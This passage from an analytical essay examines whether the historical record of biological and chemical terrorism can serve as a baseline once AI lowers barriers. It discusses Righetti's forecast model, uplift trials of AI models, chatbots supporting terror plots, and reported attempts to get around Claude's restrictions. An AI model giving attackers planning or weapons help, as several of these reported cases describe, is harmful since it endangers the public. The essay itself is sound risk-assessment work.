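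An analyst can instead model the steps of an attack separately, which makes it possible to change one without discarding the rest. In *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) built such a model from 42 linked factors, including the attackers' skills and the emergency response. They estimated some of the probabilities from 287 past cases and took many of the rest from four experts or from conditions in the city they studied. The model gave a 60 percent chance of major casualties with every factor at its worst and a chance close to zero with every factor at its best. These results show that the model responds in the right direction, but its probabilities could still be badly wrong.

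### Epidemics and survivorship

Tail models also assume that the same process produces small and large attacks. That assumption is reasonable for bombs, and perhaps for poisons, because a larger toll mostly means that more people were within reach. It fails for a contagious disease, because the toll depends mainly on how many people each patient infects.

If each patient infects an average of 0.5 other people, an outbreak that starts with 10 people ends with about 20 cases. If the average is 0.9, it ends with about 100. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, medicine or changes in behaviour stop it. A small change in the pathogen can therefore make the difference between a local outbreak and a pandemic, and we can learn almost nothing about which changes would do so from the sizes of past attacks with anthrax, ricin or salmonella. A power law fitted to those attacks could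 overstate the chance of 1,000 deaths and still understate the chance of a million.

Survivorship bias also affects estimates of extinction risk. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so any history people can read contains none, whether the risk was high or low. If the annual risk had been 1 percent, humanity would have had a 70 percent chance of surviving the past 35 years, and the survivors would have seen the same empty record as people in a world with no risk. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival, but it is clearly weaker evidence than an outsider's count would be. The bias does not affect estimates for smaller attacks, because even an attack that killed a million people would leave plenty of others to record it.

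## Whether the record is a usable prior once AI lowers barriers

The expected number of biological catastrophes is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. A record with no catastrophes limits only the product, not either factor alone. Better tools would mainly raise the chance of success, so a forecast for a world with AI depends on whether catastrophes have been absent because there were few serious attempts or because each had a low chance of success.

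### Two worlds with the same empty record

Suppose a catastrophe means a biological attack that kills thousands of people. In World A, we would expect 10 serious attempts in 35 years, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success. In World B, we would expect 0.1 attempts over the same period, each with a 50 percent chance of success.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts in 35 years | 10 | 0.1 |
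| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 50% |
| Expected catastrophes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of no catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of success with much better tools | 5% | 100% |
| Expected catastrophes with those tools | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one with those tools | 39% | 10% |

People in either world would most likely see no catastrophe and calculate the same base rate. But better tools could raise the risk tenfold in World A and at most twofold in World B, where an attempt already has a 50% chance of success.

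The twofold limit in World B holds only if the number of attempts stays the same. If attempts are rare there because hardly anyone wants mass death, better tools will not add many. But if they are rare because people who want mass death know they lack the ability and never start, better tools could lead to more attempts as well as more capable ones.

### What the known attempts suggest

Unlike successes, failed attempts can help tell the worlds apart, because World A should have produced about ten serious failures since 1990 and World B probably none.

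Aum Shinrikyo clearly counts as one, and Al-Qaeda is a borderline case. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) reports that American forces in Afghanistan found laboratories for chemical and biological research, along with written plans and videotapes of experiments. But the group lost the laboratories before it could use a biological weapon.

One or two serious attempts fit neither world well. In World A, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 0.3 percent. In World B, the chance of seeing even one would be about 10 percent, and the chance of two or more about 0.5 percent. A world with one or two attempts and a success rate of 2.5 to 5 percent fits better and still gives 0.05 expected catastrophes. In that world, the chance of success could rise at least twentyfold before reaching 100 percent.

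Unnoticed failures would make World A more plausible. If only one serious attempt in five were discovered, World A would produce about two known cases. The record for toxins already looks more like World A. Peter Bergen, writing in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), finds that terrorists' ricin weapons were almost always duds. He lists cases from Britain, Germany and India in which militants tried to make ricin or had the material for it, but none used it as a weapon. Ricin can't spread from person to person, though, so even competent plotters would have been unlikely to kill thousands.

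The two worlds may also describe different groups of people at the same time. Experienced virologists resemble World B, since they might well succeed but almost never try, while untrained plotters resemble World A. The main worry about AI is that it could give some of the virologists' ability to plotters who don't share their reluctance.

### From past cases to a yearly probability

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy institute, estimates the chance that a lone attacker or very small group will engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. His forecast treats skilled and unskilled people separately. His baseline is 0.15 percent a year, or 0.05 expected epidemics over 35 years, the same as in the two worlds.

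He multiplies the number of people with enough money and education by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles and the police, and the share who would try in a given year. He assumes that one release in five would grow into an epidemic. In his AI scenario, an AI system enables another 10 percent of science and technology graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. The table gives his central figures, and arrows show where the AI scenario changes them.

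| Group | People worldwide | Could make a virus | Would get past other obstacles | Would try each year, per million capable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The forecast uses historical data mainly in the last two columns. For the practical obstacles, Righetti uses an edition of START's CBRN database with 581 events, 263 of which he counts as successes. For individuals who sought biological agents, he counts 10 successes out of 48, or 21 percent. He describes the totals as attempts to obtain a weapon and the successes as cases where the attempt worked. However, the figures closely match Binder's counts of events and attacks, so they more likely show how many recorded plots led to an attempted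 attack. A plotter who released something harmless would then count as a success.

Righetti's other comparisons range widely. In Carus's survey, 8 of 14 terrorists who were interested in a biological agent acquired one. Only 2 of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. A range from 6 to 78 percent hardly constrains the answer, so his final figures are mostly judgement. He sets them fairly high because someone who can do the laboratory work is probably competent at other things too. (His summary table labels these figures as the share "caught or stopped", but his totals only work if they are the share who get through.)

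The evidence on willingness is even thinner. Righetti starts from the rarity of murder, citing a US homicide rate of about 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year. Wanting to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers must be far rarer. He notes that few terrorists are publicly known to have sought biological weapons for mass murder, and that those few worked with agents that don't cause epidemics. Still, several experts he interviewed thought an attempt was plausible about once in a generation. Some thought Aum and Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been within their reach.

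Multiplied together, his baseline figures imply that someone able to make and release a virus tries to do so about once every 115 years. The absence of such cases since 1990 fits that rate well, but it is also just barely compatible with a rate ten times higher. The record therefore rules out very high estimates of willingness, but it is only weak evidence for his estimate.

If his rates applied to everyone in the three groups, including people without the ability, two or three people a year would spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic virus. That would be about 90 people since 1990, far more than are known. Perhaps nearly all of them failed at home and left no trace. If not, unskilled people seldom try, and we have almost no evidence of what they would do if they could succeed.

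### Why 0.15 percent becomes about 1 percent

In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1 percent, because he assumes the newcomers are less willing to attack than the experts. The share of the risk that comes from people with biology PhDs falls from about two thirds in the baseline to less than one fifth in the scenario.

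The forecast is therefore very sensitive to how willing the newcomers are. The table below recalculates the scenario from his central figures.

| Newcomers' willingness to try | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Unchanged from the baseline | 0.8% |
| Doubled, as Righetti assumes | 1.4% |
| Equal to that of biology PhDs | About 8% |

The middle row is higher than his published 1 percent because he got the 1 percent by running a simulation with a range for each figure instead of multiplying single values. His 90 percent range for the scenario is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1 percent for the baseline and 0.6 percent for the scenario.

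There is some reason to doubt that graduates would be so much less willing than PhDs. Bergen's CTC Sentinel article cites his earlier study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, which found that more than half had attended university. More than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering, and engineers would fall into Righetti's graduate group. But these men chose bombs and hijacked aircraft, so their degrees don't show that they would have wanted to start an epidemic.

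### How much weight the past deserves

Sceptics think the historical record is still a strong guide to future risk. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, grants that AI can gather published information on dangerous agents. He doubts that an angry loner with a high school education could then handle the material safely, transport it and spread it effectively. If he is right, the difficulty of the physical work will keep failure rates high, and AI will change the base rate only slightly.

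Past forecasts partly support the sceptics. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. According to World Politics Review's *Bioterrorism, Al-Qaida, and the Scientific Revolution*, a US commission warned in 2008 that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Crude chemical attacks occurred in both periods, so both forecasts came true on a loose reading, but no attack came close to the biological disaster the commission feared most. Newer forecasts may be easier to judge, since Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions.

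Other researchers think the record contains almost no usable information. Anterola and colleagues call the calibration of a biological baseline "fundamentally counterfactual". Analysts can use incident data to correct an overestimate of how often cyberattacks succeed. For sophisticated biological attacks, they argue, nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm, so each figure in a model is an expert's opinion.

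They are right about the harm from an epidemic, which no attacker has ever caused, but their claim is too strong when applied to attempts. Aum and R.I.S.E., the Chicago group that wanted to kill most of humanity, both worked with pathogens, and investigators documented what they did. Those cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they make it hard to believe that dozens of well-equipped groups are trying every year.

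A related argument is that the past was safe because of conditions that have ended. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, Audrey Kurth Cronin writes that dangerous biology used to be confined to secret laboratories with highly trained staff, whereas many people can now alter microbes. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) goes further, saying the barriers to engineering a pandemic have already fallen. Its example is Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, who took a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023 and said a chatbot had told him which ingredients to get. But Casagrande is a scientist and had not assembled the ingredients, so his demonstration concerned access to information, not a beginner's ability to do the laboratory work.

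Righetti's method falls between these two positions. He uses history and expert judgement to estimate how many people would try, then adjusts how many could succeed to account for AI. This is the most defensible use of the record, because motives are likely to change more slowly than tools. But motives partly depend on tools. Talk of how easy biological weapons were to make first drew al-Qaeda's attention to them, so past interest may understate future interest.

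### Trials of AI assistance

The best test of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

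Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. This is evidence against a tenfold increase from the models of mid-2025. The largest gain compatible with the result is about 6 percentage points, less than the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, although his test would use graduates and last three months.

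The result may be out of date, because models have improved greatly since then. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from written tests and from the companies themselves. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. Anthropic's trials compare the plans that people write with and without AI. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2. Reviewers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no error ranges, so both changes between models could be due to chance.

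Anthropic found no plan that was both much improved by Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, and likely to succeed. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These results make an increase in the chance of success more plausible than it was in 2025, but they don't show how large it would be. AI seems to help most with knowledge and planning, and Anterola and colleagues point out that even a large gain in these areas may do little while the physical steps remain hard. They also warn that laboratory automation is making those steps easier, so past failure rates there may not last.

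### How terrorists have used AI so far

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots that AI chatbots supported. ICCT researchers have identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. These cases show that attackers now turn to chatbots, but not that the plots depended on them, since many attackers would have found similar information elsewhere.

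Two other counts mainly give examples involving conventional weapons. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of plots from 2025 in which people used AI to learn about explosives, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has linked AI to 30 cases that killed more than 70 people in total. Its example is a car bomb that killed at least a dozen people in New Delhi in November 2025, after a member of the cell researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube.

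The non-profit also tested 27 AI models with nearly 2,500 prompts and found usable content in about a third of the responses. ICCT and Bergen describe this as a third of the models rather than a third of the responses. The test measured what the models would output, not whether someone could act on it.

The most detailed account of a group using AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, who said the group used chatbots to plan attacks and build more powerful explosives. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI "remains conventional". One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen of them died in training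 and eight made the jump, which suggests that people with AI instructions can still be far from having the practical skill to carry them out.

In a September assessment in CTC Sentinel, Bergen attributes terrorists' past failures with such weapons to high barriers. He forecasts that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens, citing Stanford researchers who used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none harmful to people, and warnings from the heads of AI companies.

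That evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Bergen's. The Stanford team had expertise and a laboratory, and Bergen says that such work is still highly complex. Company leaders know their models well, but they are not experts on terrorists, and they benefit when people think their products are powerful. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin were more cautious in CTC Sentinel in May 2026. They found that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but saw limited evidence that it fundamentally changes terrorism.

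The absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence so far. Capable chatbots have existed for only a few years, and Righetti's higher estimate of 1 percent a year would still give a 97 percent chance of no epidemic in three years.

### Motives, ordinary weapons and defence

AI could change how many people attempt attacks as well as how often they succeed. ICCT cites research suggesting that chatbots can reinforce a user's radicalisation, and that job losses and isolation caused by AI could create new grievances. Those grievances may lead to more attacks on data centres or company executives rather than on the general population. The effect on biological terrorism would depend on whether AI increases the number of people who want to kill indiscriminately, which nobody has measured.

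Righetti's survey of experts and forecasters suggests that most science graduates who could make a virus today would need at least six months of effort. An AI system could also raise the number who succeed by keeping frustrated beginners from giving up, even if it taught them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere.

Olvera points out that AI also makes the alternatives to biological weapons easier to use. Broekaert and Clarke summarise Cronin's theory that extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. Guns and vehicles fit that description much better than a virus does. Bergen notes that the gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. The people most likely to switch to pathogens are those who want to kill more people than a bomb could.

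Defenders benefit from AI too. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to strengthen counter-terrorism tools while lowering some barriers for extremists. Stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders would directly reduce Righetti's estimates, because fewer people would get past the practical obstacles. Better vaccines and drugs would reduce the harm from an epidemic without changing how often people try to start one.

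AI companies may also be able to supply evidence about attempts that historians have lacked. Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which foreign scientists tried to get around Claude's restrictions on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Anthropic closed their accounts but said their motives might have been innocent. Five ambiguous cases can't establish a rate, but if companies published such counts every year and followed up on what the users were trying to do, researchers could start to learn how many serious attempts fail before anyone notices them.
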